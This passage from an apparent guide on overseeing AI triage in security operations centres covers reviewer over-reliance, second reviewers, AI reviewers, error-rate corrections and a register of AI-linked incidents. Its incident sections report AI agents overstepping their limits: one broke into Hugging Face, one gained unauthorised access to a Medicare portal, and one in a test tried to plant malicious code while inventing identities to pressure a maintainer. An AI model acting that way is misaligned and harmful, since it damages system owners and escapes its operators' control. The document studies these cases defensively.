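The result weakens the case for human review only when reviewers can see the agent's verdict. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent wrongly closes 20. Without review, all 20 go unnoticed. At the trial's rates, reviewers would catch about 11 if they could see the verdict and about 17 if they could not. Since they would catch more than half even with the verdict visible, "little benefit" seems too strong for either kind of review.

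Blind review takes more time in total. Control analysts spent about 2.4 minutes on a harmless email and Aware analysts about 1.8. (Bono's table labels these as seconds, but they add up to the reported totals only if they are minutes.) The Control group also raised more than twice as many false alarms on harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly, and each of those would need a second look. But if the second look takes another 2.4 minutes, both kinds of review need roughly 80 minutes for each attack that the first reviewer catches among the agent's closures in the trial's queue.

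A SOC can follow Bono's advice for daily triage and still hide the AI's verdict from reviewers when they check a random sample of closures. At the trial's rates, reviewers would recognise about five of nine missed attacks in the sample if they saw the verdict and seven or eight if they didn't, so showing it would lead the SOC to overestimate how well its AI performs.

The 46% may not hold in practice. Microsoft was testing its own product before general release, and the errors were synthetic. The reasons given for a real mistake could be more persuasive than those borrowed for the test, or they could contain a slip that an analyst would spot. The briefing also matters, because a hurried analyst who has just learned that such verdicts are 95% correct has a sensible reason to agree. The temptation to agree may be even stronger in a working SOC, where often far more than 95% of closures are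 correct.

### Why reviewers defer to the AI

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Asked to rate five risks of language models, the practitioners rated over-reliance highest in almost all interviews, above fabricated output and data leaks. They feared above all that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and let an attack through.

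The practitioners mostly blamed human factors. Inexperienced analysts trust the AI more, and tired or rushed analysts accept its answer as a shortcut. Some felt less responsible for decisions they shared with a machine. One manager described how an analyst skips a check once because the tool has been working well, then skips it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify the output.

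These are opinions, and the study didn't measure how often analysts accepted wrong answers. Its participants were volunteers who had all used language models, and most came from Western Europe. The interviewers also raised over-reliance as one of the five risks, which may have made it more prominent. Still, the concern fits what happened in Microsoft's trial.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A SOC should therefore hide the AI's verdict even from senior reviewers.

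The AI's tone can also affect a reviewer's judgment. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people who weren't professional analysts as they worked on phishing emails or network intrusions with an AI's help. The help improved their results, but they were more likely to accept answers that sounded confident, whether or not the answers were correct. The study was small and used older models. Still, the finding is another reason to hide the AI's explanation and confidence figure along with its verdict.

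The effort needed to correct an error also affects how people review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had prepared them themselves. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors.

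The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correction takes effort. Participants with the extra work were still right slightly more often overall, 68% of the time against 66%, because they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. In a SOC, though, missing an error usually does more harm than questioning a correct verdict.

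Agreeing with the AI should therefore take as much work as disagreeing, so a SOC can require reviewers to fill in the same check sheet in both cases, including the record that supports the answer.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. People with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors, so it may help to rotate reviewers instead of always relying on the person who most favours AI.

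*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work from their own field, and the survey suggests that many other participants had little reason to try hard. This is a fair objection to applying Beck and colleagues' results to a SOC, but a weaker objection to applying the results of Microsoft's trial, which used professional analysts, real emails and performance pay.

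### What the second reviewer is for

People can reject good advice once they have committed to an answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups were more likely to disregard correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

This is one reason to bring in a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without AI advice, casts the deciding vote. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points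 more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

But the voting procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. The table covers only cases in which the first person disagreed with the AI.

| AI's answer | One person with AI advice ended up right | Second person's vote was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 80% | 47% |

Majority voting did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. But a SOC reviews AI outputs to find the cases where the AI was wrong, and in those cases a majority vote would have rejected 53% of the first person's correct objections. Hard cases tend to mislead several people in the same way, including the second person.

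The second reviewer in a SOC should investigate the first reviewer's objection, not just outvote it. The second reviewer records an independent answer, then reads the first reviewer's evidence. If the first reviewer found a mail-forwarding rule that sends invoices to an outside address, the second has to explain why the rule is harmless before the alert can stay closed. If nobody can, the alert goes back into investigation.

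The number of disagreements could be large. In Microsoft's trial, Control analysts raised a false alarm on 35% of harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. At that rate, a blind reviewer would object to nearly 160 of 450 correct closures. Analysts who know their own organisation should do better, but a SOC still needs a way to settle the easy cases quickly. It could let the first reviewer withdraw an objection after seeing the AI's trace, as long as they name the record that changed their mind. A second reviewer should check some of these withdrawals, because in a few cases the first reviewer will have been right to object.

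Berger and colleagues suggest making the most skilled people second judges, since only a minority of cases reach them. In their data, the procedure with a weak second judge was less accurate than just giving the first judge AI advice.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two people should independently review some of the same cases, including ones where the first reviewer agreed with the AI. If the second reviewer sees only disputed cases, the SOC can't tell how consistently its reviewers judge the rest.

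When attacks are rare, the share of cases on which reviewers agree is a poor measure of how consistently they identify attacks. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 closed alerts. Each flags 20 as attacks, but only 10 alerts are on both lists. They agree on 98% of the alerts, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them flagged.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B doesn't flag | Total |
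|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Reviewer A doesn't flag** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 cases, or 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 alerts at random would also agree on most of them. The chance that both flag a given alert is 0.02 × 0.02, and the chance that neither does is 0.98 × 0.98, which add up to 0.9608. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Al Haddad and colleagues used for vulnerability ratings, removes this chance agreement:

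kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers had each flagged 20 alerts with none in common, they would still have agreed on 96% of cases, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the SOC removes 900 of the alerts that neither reviewer flagged, the same 20 disagreements remain, but kappa drops to about 0.38. A SOC that adds seeded attacks to its sample one month shouldn't compare that month's kappa with the previous month's. It is better to also report the four counts in the table, which show that each reviewer flagged only half of the alerts the other flagged.

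The agreement calculation should use the provisional answers reviewers gave before they saw the AI's verdict. Two reviewers who both accept a wrong verdict still count as agreeing, so agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestion, as Beck and colleagues point out.

The 20 disputed cases are more useful than the kappa figure. In some, one reviewer will have found a record the other missed, and the remedy is a better search procedure. In others, both will have seen the same evidence but disagreed about whether something, such as a failed scan of a web server, counts as an attack. A written rule can settle that, and the team should apply it to earlier cases before comparing results. In some of the remaining cases, the evidence will fit both answers.

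### When the evidence cannot settle the answer

Reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot tell" when, for example, a log has expired or an unusual login could mean either a stolen password or an employee on holiday. They are far less likely to give that answer once they have seen an AI's answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) demonstrated this effect in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, choosing questions on which the AI's advice would almost always be wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it for advice. When the advice appeared automatically, as a verdict does in most triage software, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Paying participants for right answers and charging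 them for wrong ones raised it only to 7%.

In the experiment that also measured confidence, AI access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The experiment used film trivia, which is very different from security work, and a SOC's AI is usually right. But a reviewer who knows that the evidence is inadequate should record that before a fluent explanation makes the case seem settled.

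A reviewer who answers "cannot tell" should write down what information would settle the question, who could supply it and by when. For an odd login, settling it might mean calling the employee on a known number. If the deadline passes without an answer, someone has to decide whether to reopen the alert, based on the consequences of reopening it unnecessarily and of wrongly leaving it closed.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for this. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

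p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A reviewer who thinks an alert is probably harmless but sees a 20% chance of an attack should reopen it. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a rule to escalate uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 45% and 55%. At a threshold of 9%, those alerts already qualify, so the rule changes nothing. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the approach by simulation, without human participants. A reviewer's estimate of *p* will be rough, but a rough estimate is often enough when the threshold is this low.

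Reopening a case doesn't prove that the AI missed an attack, so unresolved cases need their own line in the results. Suppose reviewers check 450 closures, confirm no missed attacks and cannot settle four cases. The sample contains between zero and four missed attacks. Scaled up to 9,000 closures a day, that is 0 to 80 missed attacks a day, before allowing for sampling error. If the team drops the four cases from the count, it will report no missed attacks even though there may have been some.

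The team should also track why cases remain unresolved. If most of them lack logs from the same source, collecting those logs will help more than adding another reviewer.

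## Using AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer is an AI system that grades the outputs of another AI system or of human analysts. It is cheap enough to run on every output, and few human teams could grade them all. But it makes mistakes, and when only a small share of outputs are wrong, most of the outputs it flags may be correct.

### How an AI reviewer works

To review a closed alert, the AI reviewer needs the alert as the triage system received it, the investigation trace and a scoring guide. The guide lists what a good closure must contain and explains what each grade means. The reviewer grades each item on the list and gives a reason for the grade. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* (2026) calls such a guide a rubric. Its sample questions include whether the analysis considered all relevant data sources and whether the reason for closing the alert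 is well documented.

Ordinary code can answer some of the questions in a guide, and only the rest need a model.

| Part of the output | Code can check | A model or person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The cited log line exists and contains the quoted values | The line supports the conclusion |
| Searches | Each query ran to the end and covered the time of the alert | These were the right searches for this alert |
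| Accounts | The name in the query matches the name in the alert | A second account belongs to the same person |
| Actions | An authorised person approved the action | The action suited the threat |

Checks written in code give the same answer every time and cost almost nothing to run, so a SOC should run them first. In the invented payroll case, the AI searched for "dosei" instead of the clerk's full email address. If the alert contained the full address, a few lines of code could have caught the mismatch.

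### The argument for reviewing every output

The consulting firm PwC, which sells an AI reviewer for SOC tickets, argues that teams usually sample about 10% of their work and that this is too little. A sample may show that an analyst skipped a step once, but not whether the step was also skipped in dozens of other tickets. Expel, which used daily samples in 2021, now says its platform uses AI to help review all of its analysts' work.

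The argument is strongest for faults that affect only a few cases. Suppose one bad search led to six wrong closures in a month. A random 10% sample would include none of them 53% of the time and exactly one 35% of the time. Reviewers would see two or more, and so have a chance of noticing the pattern, only 11% of the time.

It is weaker for PwC's example, in which analysts apply a phishing procedure inconsistently in nearly a third of cases. In a month with 300 phishing cases, a 10% sample would include about ten inconsistent ones. A team that missed a fault this common probably failed to group its findings by type of case.

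The main objection is that an AI reviewer can examine every case and still miss many of the errors. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the good ones (its specificity).

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

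The reviewer flags 575 of 10,000 outputs, and only 80 of those flags, or about 14%, are real errors. At ten minutes each, analysts would need 96 hours to check them all. PwC says its product cuts hands-on quality checks to about an hour a week, which is enough time for six flags. If the errors are missed attacks and only one output in 1,000 is wrong, only 1.6% of the flags are real errors.

The flags are still useful, because analysts who checked 575 outputs at random would find about six errors instead of 80. To waste fewer checks, a SOC should mainly reduce the number of good outputs the reviewer flags. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase the share of flags that are real errors to 45%, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% would increase it only to 16%.

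The other 20 errors are now among the outputs that passed review. They may all have the same cause, because a reviewer that can't recognise one kind of error will miss it however many cases it examines. With the six bad searches, an AI reviewer that checked every case would find either most of the wrong closures or none. Someone therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the outputs the AI reviewer clears.

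Neither company publishes the sensitivity or specificity of its reviewer. Both are promoting their own services and describe reviews of human analysts' work. Expel adds that people must still review the findings and decide what to do about them.

### How well AI grades SOC reports

Okada and colleagues at Panasonic measured how closely AI grades match practitioners' grades. They gave the AI their checklist for SOC reports. The checklist's eleven criteria include explaining the effect on the business, comparing the event with past behaviour and stating where the SOC's responsibility ends.

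Their system, MESSALA, grades each checklist item from 1 to 5 in stages. One call to a model grades the item with a simple prompt. Another breaks the item down into specific questions about the report. If the report attributes strange network traffic to maintenance work, for instance, the questions include whether the report describes the work and whether the work's timing matches the traffic. The system then grades the item using these questions, compares that grade with the one from the simple prompt and assigns a final grade.

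The test used 40 real reports from factories, buildings and IT systems, plus ten written by a language model. The researchers compared 755 AI grades with grades from five practitioners and, for part of the set, from two of the researchers. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the AI put the items in the same order as people did, and 0 means there was no relationship. The typical error (root mean square error) is in points on the five-point scale.

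| Model | Rank correlation, simple prompt | Rank correlation, MESSALA | Typical error, simple prompt | Typical error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

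For the best two models, MESSALA hardly improved the order of the grades, but it reduced the typical error by almost a third. Grades from the simple prompt tended to be too high. A SOC should therefore check both rank correlation and typical error, because a reviewer that gave every item one point too many would still have a perfect rank correlation. Even with MESSALA, the typical error was about one point, which is enough for a doubtful report to be graded as acceptable.

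Okada and colleagues also planted faults in 44 good reports, such as removing the reasons for a conclusion. MESSALA clearly identified 29 of the faults, partly identified nine and missed six. The researchers report a detection rate of 86.4%, which includes the partly identified faults. Without those, the rate was 66%, compared with 36% for the simple prompt. The researchers don't say how often MESSALA criticised a sound report, so this test measures its sensitivity but not its specificity. One experienced practitioner complained that MESSALA made too much of minor issues.

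The study provides little evidence about missed attacks, because all 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless and none is described as wrong. MESSALA also received only the finished report, not the logs, so it could check whether an analyst had explained a conclusion but not whether the conclusion was true. A clear, well-organised report on the payroll alert could have scored well even though the AI had searched for the wrong account name.

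Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. With GPT-4.1 mini, grading a report on ten checklist items took 196 seconds and cost 4.2 cents. At that price, grading 9,000 closures would cost about $380 a day.

### Reviewers that accept false assurances

An AI reviewer usually reads other tools' conclusions, some of which will be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI models respond to such errors when they check software for security flaws. The models read short pieces of C and C++ code with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each piece of code came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired.

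The researchers altered some of the notes to claim either that the flawed version contained a safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or that the repaired version lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). In both cases, the model could have discovered the error by reading the code. Across the whole study, the researchers ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

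False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed versions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. Four of seven other models found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any model. They sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

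The models could often spot false assurances but didn't check for them. During audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, as measured by a word-matching rule that undercounts both. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

An AI system's reasons for closing an alert are also assurances. "No other activity on this account" gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking, just as "this value is checked" does in code. The claim may be wrong because a search failed, the data was out of date, or an attacker planted it. The experiment involved code, so the effect may be larger or smaller for alerts, but the result suggests that a SOC should have its AI reviewer check the reasons for closing an alert especially carefully.

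Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, an increase that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the assurance didn't help.

A separate checking step worked better. One call checked every claim against the code, and the auditing call then received a list of the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the contradicted claims without mentioning them helped less.

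The check also makes mistakes. With deepseek-chat, it rejected 45% of true warnings about missing safeguards. A SOC that used a similar check should be wary of letting it dismiss reasons for escalating an alert.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A second AI opinion is useful only if the reviewer can avoid the first system's mistakes. A SOC can make the reviewer more independent by giving it a separate context, using a different model or having it collect fresh evidence.

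A reviewer with a separate context doesn't read the first system's reasoning before forming a judgement. In ALERT-BENCH, models that reviewed their own verdicts in the same context introduced more errors than they corrected. Liu and Gao's experiment offers only indirect support for a separate context, because its separate checking call reviewed a static analyser's claims rather than another AI system's verdict. The call clearly helped only one of the two models.

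Liu and Gao didn't test whether a different model would have been a better checker. The research on correlated errors suggests that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives another example. Two AI judges, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Mistral Large, graded answers to biology questions. Both were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Google's Gemma 3 12B than when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B, so using a judge from a different developer didn't solve the problem.

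Fresh evidence means the reviewer runs its own searches instead of reading the stored results. In the payroll case, a different model with a separate context would still see empty results for "dosei" and might well agree with the closure. A new search under the full email address would return 31 records. Fresh evidence is therefore probably the most important of these safeguards against missed attacks, but neither Okada and colleagues nor Liu and Gao tested it. The code auditors could see the whole function, while a SOC reviewer has to decide where in the logs to look.

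### Correcting the error rate for the reviewer's mistakes

However independent the reviewer is, a SOC can't report its flag rate as the error rate. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of outputs when only 1% are wrong. The flags include a share *se* (sensitivity) of the wrong outputs and a share 1 − *sp* (one minus specificity) of the good ones. If *p* is the true error rate and *q* the share flagged, then

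q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q + sp − 1) ÷ (se + sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

To estimate the AI reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, the SOC has people judge a random sample of outputs without seeing the AI reviewer's grades. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find ten wrong. The AI reviewer had flagged eight of those ten and 50 of the 990 good outputs. Its estimated sensitivity is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, and its estimated specificity is 940 ÷ 990, or 94.9%. The corrected error rate is 0.93%.

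The method treats the human labels as correct. If people and the AI reviewer overlook the same attacks, the reviewer will seem more sensitive than it is.

The correction becomes unstable when Youden's J (*se* + *sp* − 1) is close to zero. At zero, the reviewer flags good and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about the error rate. The formula divides by J, so small errors in the other figures have a larger effect as J shrinks. If J fell from 0.75 to 0.10, the same errors would have 7.5 times the effect.

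Rare errors cause trouble even when J is high. In the example, an estimated specificity of 96% instead of 95% would raise the corrected error rate from 1% to 2.3%, and an estimate of 94% would make it −0.3%, which is impossible. The approximate standard error that Lee and colleagues use shows why:

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

Here *n* is the number of outputs the AI reviewed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and wrong outputs in the labelled sample. When *p* is small, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity (the middle term). With 10,000 AI reviews and the 1,000 human labels above, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the true rate could be from 0 to about 3%.

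The human labels alone give a better estimate. Ten errors in 1,000 outputs is a rate of 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected AI estimate is more precise than human review alone. To meet it with an error rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the AI reviewer would have to clear more than 99.5% of good outputs. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, none of the seven AI judges met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier test.

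A related method corrects the AI average by the mean difference between human and AI judgements. Count each wrong output as 1 and each good one as 0. Then

corrected rate = AI rate on all outputs + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

In the example, people judged 1.0% of the sample to be wrong and the AI flagged 5.8%, a difference of −4.8 percentage points. Adding this difference to the AI's overall flag rate of 5.75% gives an estimated error rate of 0.95%. The method avoids the worst instability because it doesn't divide by J.

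Fiedler tests a refined version, known as PPI++, which adjusts how much the AI grades count:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate on all outputs − AI rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the plain difference method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In the example, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.14, which gives 0.99%. The 10,000 AI grades add about as much precision as 100 more human labels would.

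A SOC can gain more by using the flags to decide which outputs people review. Suppose analysts have time for 1,000 reviews. They check all 575 flagged outputs and a random 425 of the 9,425 that the AI reviewer cleared, then weight the results as in any stratified sample. On average they would find about 81 errors, compared with ten in a simple random sample of 1,000. The standard error of the estimated total number of errors would fall from about 30 to 21. Analysts can calculate this estimate without knowing the AI reviewer's sensitivity or specificity, so it remains valid even if the AI reviewer is poor.

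### When the triage model changes

Labelling takes a lot of work, so a SOC may want to reuse the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier month. Lee and colleagues show that the first correction formula still works if the share of wrong outputs changes, provided that the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The plain difference method becomes biased when that share changes, because the average difference depends on it.

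A new triage model can break the condition. It may write more fluently or make a different kind of mistake, and the reviewer may then catch fewer of its errors. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that false gap to 33 points, and the 95% interval of 19 to 49 points made it look certain that Gemma 3 was less accurate.

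PPI++ with separate human labels for each model identified the better model but overestimated its lead as 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before sharing any labels between them, but that check isn't sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. To find out whether a new triage model is better than the old one, a SOC therefore needs fresh human labels for the outputs of both.

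## Tracking incidents in which AI played a part

A SOC can learn how often its AI is wrong by reviewing the AI's outputs, but it learns little about how much damage the errors do. To assess the damage, it has to start from its security incidents and identify those that an AI system helped cause. It should keep a separate register of these incidents, because a single one can involve thousands of outputs, more than one organisation, and AI systems that the SOC doesn't run.

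### Errors, near misses and incidents

An output error is a wrong verdict, statement or action, regardless of its consequences. It becomes a near miss if a person or another control catches the error before it causes harm. An AI-linked incident is a security incident that an AI system's output, action or failure helped to cause, worsen or hide.

The hypothetical payroll case, in which the AI closed the alert about an attacker who was forwarding invoices, could fall under any of these headings. The closure was an output error from the moment the AI made it. If an analyst had reopened the alert before any invoices were forwarded, it would have been a near miss. The reviewer found the mistake only after twelve days, and if any invoices were forwarded in that time, the case is an AI-linked incident.

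Most output errors don't need to go into the register. Of the 40 errors in the earlier example of a month's coding, the team would examine each of the ten missed attacks, since any of them could have led to an incident. The 30 false alarms can stay in the review records, except any that the AI acted on, for instance by locking an account.

Near misses are worth recording even though they cause no harm. A press release from the security company Arctic Wolf, published on ITWeb, describes one from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Only the maintainer's attention protected the project. By recording such cases, a team can see how often it depends on this kind of luck.

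### The test for an AI link

To decide whether an incident is AI-linked, the team asks whether the outcome would have been different without the AI's output or action. The register needs four possible answers because yes or no won't fit every case.

| Answer | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Caused | Without the AI, there would have been no incident | The AI locks 60 nurses out of their accounts over a false alarm |
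| Contributed | The incident would have happened anyway, but would probably have been smaller or shorter | The payroll attacker keeps access for twelve days |
| No link | The outcome would have been the same | The AI closes one alert about an intrusion while an analyst is already working on another |
| Unknown | The evidence cannot settle the question | The logs expired before anyone looked |

The difficult part is deciding what "without the AI" means. The fairest comparison is with the procedure the SOC would follow if it switched the AI off that day. If the team instead imagines a perfect analyst, it will blame the AI for every missed attack, even though real analysts miss some too, as the 17% in Microsoft's phishing trial shows. If it imagines a SOC too busy to open the alert, it will almost never find the AI at fault. The team should write the procedure down once and use it for every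 case, so that its answers don't depend on who is judging.

In the payroll case, suppose that without the AI the alert would have gone to a night analyst who normally responds within an hour. The attacker would still have got in, so the AI didn't cause the break-in. But the AI probably let the attacker stay for twelve days instead of an hour or two, and the harm to record against it is whatever the attacker did in the extra time.

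An AI failure can count as playing a part in an incident even if the AI produced no output. If the triage system stops working over a weekend and an attack sits in the backlog until Monday, the team should apply the same test.

### Three kinds of AI-linked incident

The register should say which AI system was involved and who ran it, because that determines where the evidence is.

- **The SOC's own AI.** It missed an attack or took a harmful action, such as locking out employees who had done nothing wrong. The SOC or its vendor has the investigation trace.
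- **Another AI system in the organisation.** A coding assistant might publish a password along with some code, or a customer service chatbot might reveal another customer's order. The records are with another department, which may not have kept them.
- **An outside AI agent.** The agent broke in, and whoever ran it has the records of what it did. The victim has only the logs of its own systems and may not know whom to ask.

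Different organisations can record the same event differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI would record this as a breach caused by its own AI, and Hugging Face as an intrusion by an outside agent. One organisation may also need to record an incident in two categories. If an outside agent breaks in and the SOC's AI closes the alert about it, the SOC has two separate faults to investigate.

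Ordinary attacks by people who used AI belong under a separate tag in the general incident records. A criminal who uses a chatbot to polish a phishing email would probably have sent a clumsier one without it, and nobody can say whether that one would have worked. If these attacks went in the register, they would also likely be so numerous that they would crowd out everything else.

Intent is a poor basis for classifying these incidents, because the victim often can't know it at first. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. At that point it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but not who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. It is simpler to record whether an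 agent carried out the intrusion itself, and to keep a separate field for intent that can be marked "unknown" until someone finds out.

### What the register records

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Kind | Own SOC AI, other internal AI, outside agent, or more than one |
| AI link | Caused, contributed or unknown, with the reason and the name of the person who decided |
| System | Product, model version, prompt version and who operated it |
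| Permissions | What the system could read, change or run, and which safeguards were off |
| Who noticed | A person, a monitoring tool, the victim or an outsider, and how |
| Earlier warnings | Alerts or reports that somebody saw but didn't act on |
| Start | The first AI output or action that changed the outcome |
| Discovery | When a person first recognised the incident |
| Containment | When the AI could do no further harm |
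| Notification | When the affected party was told, and when it acknowledged the message |
| Harm | What the AI reached, changed or disrupted, and what is still uncertain |
| Evidence | Which logs exist, where they are and what they lack |
| Corrective action | What will change, who is responsible and by when |

Near misses go on the same form, with the harm the error could have caused. Entries for missed attacks should also point to the review record for the closed alert.

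Many of these entries will need revising, so the register should keep the old versions with their dates. The four incident dates should use one time zone, preferably UTC. Two cases from 2026 show why both precautions matter and how far apart the four dates can be.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was meant to use published statistics but instead gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

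| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin to validate the report, and repairs are under way |
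| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay between the access and the email as 84 days. It counts from 18 June, the UTC date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. With both dates in the same time zone, the delay was 83 days. The difference is trivial here, but in an incident that lasts only hours, mixing time zones could make the discovery appear to come before the start.

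The 83 days are more useful split into two delays. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the access, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, while the second depends on how quickly a company decides to disclose what it already knows. A register with only a start date and a notification date would not show the two delays separately.

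Services Australia did not itself detect the intrusion. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the prime minister promised an investigation into why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. A SOC can find missed incidents in a similar way, by searching closed alerts after it confirms a new incident.

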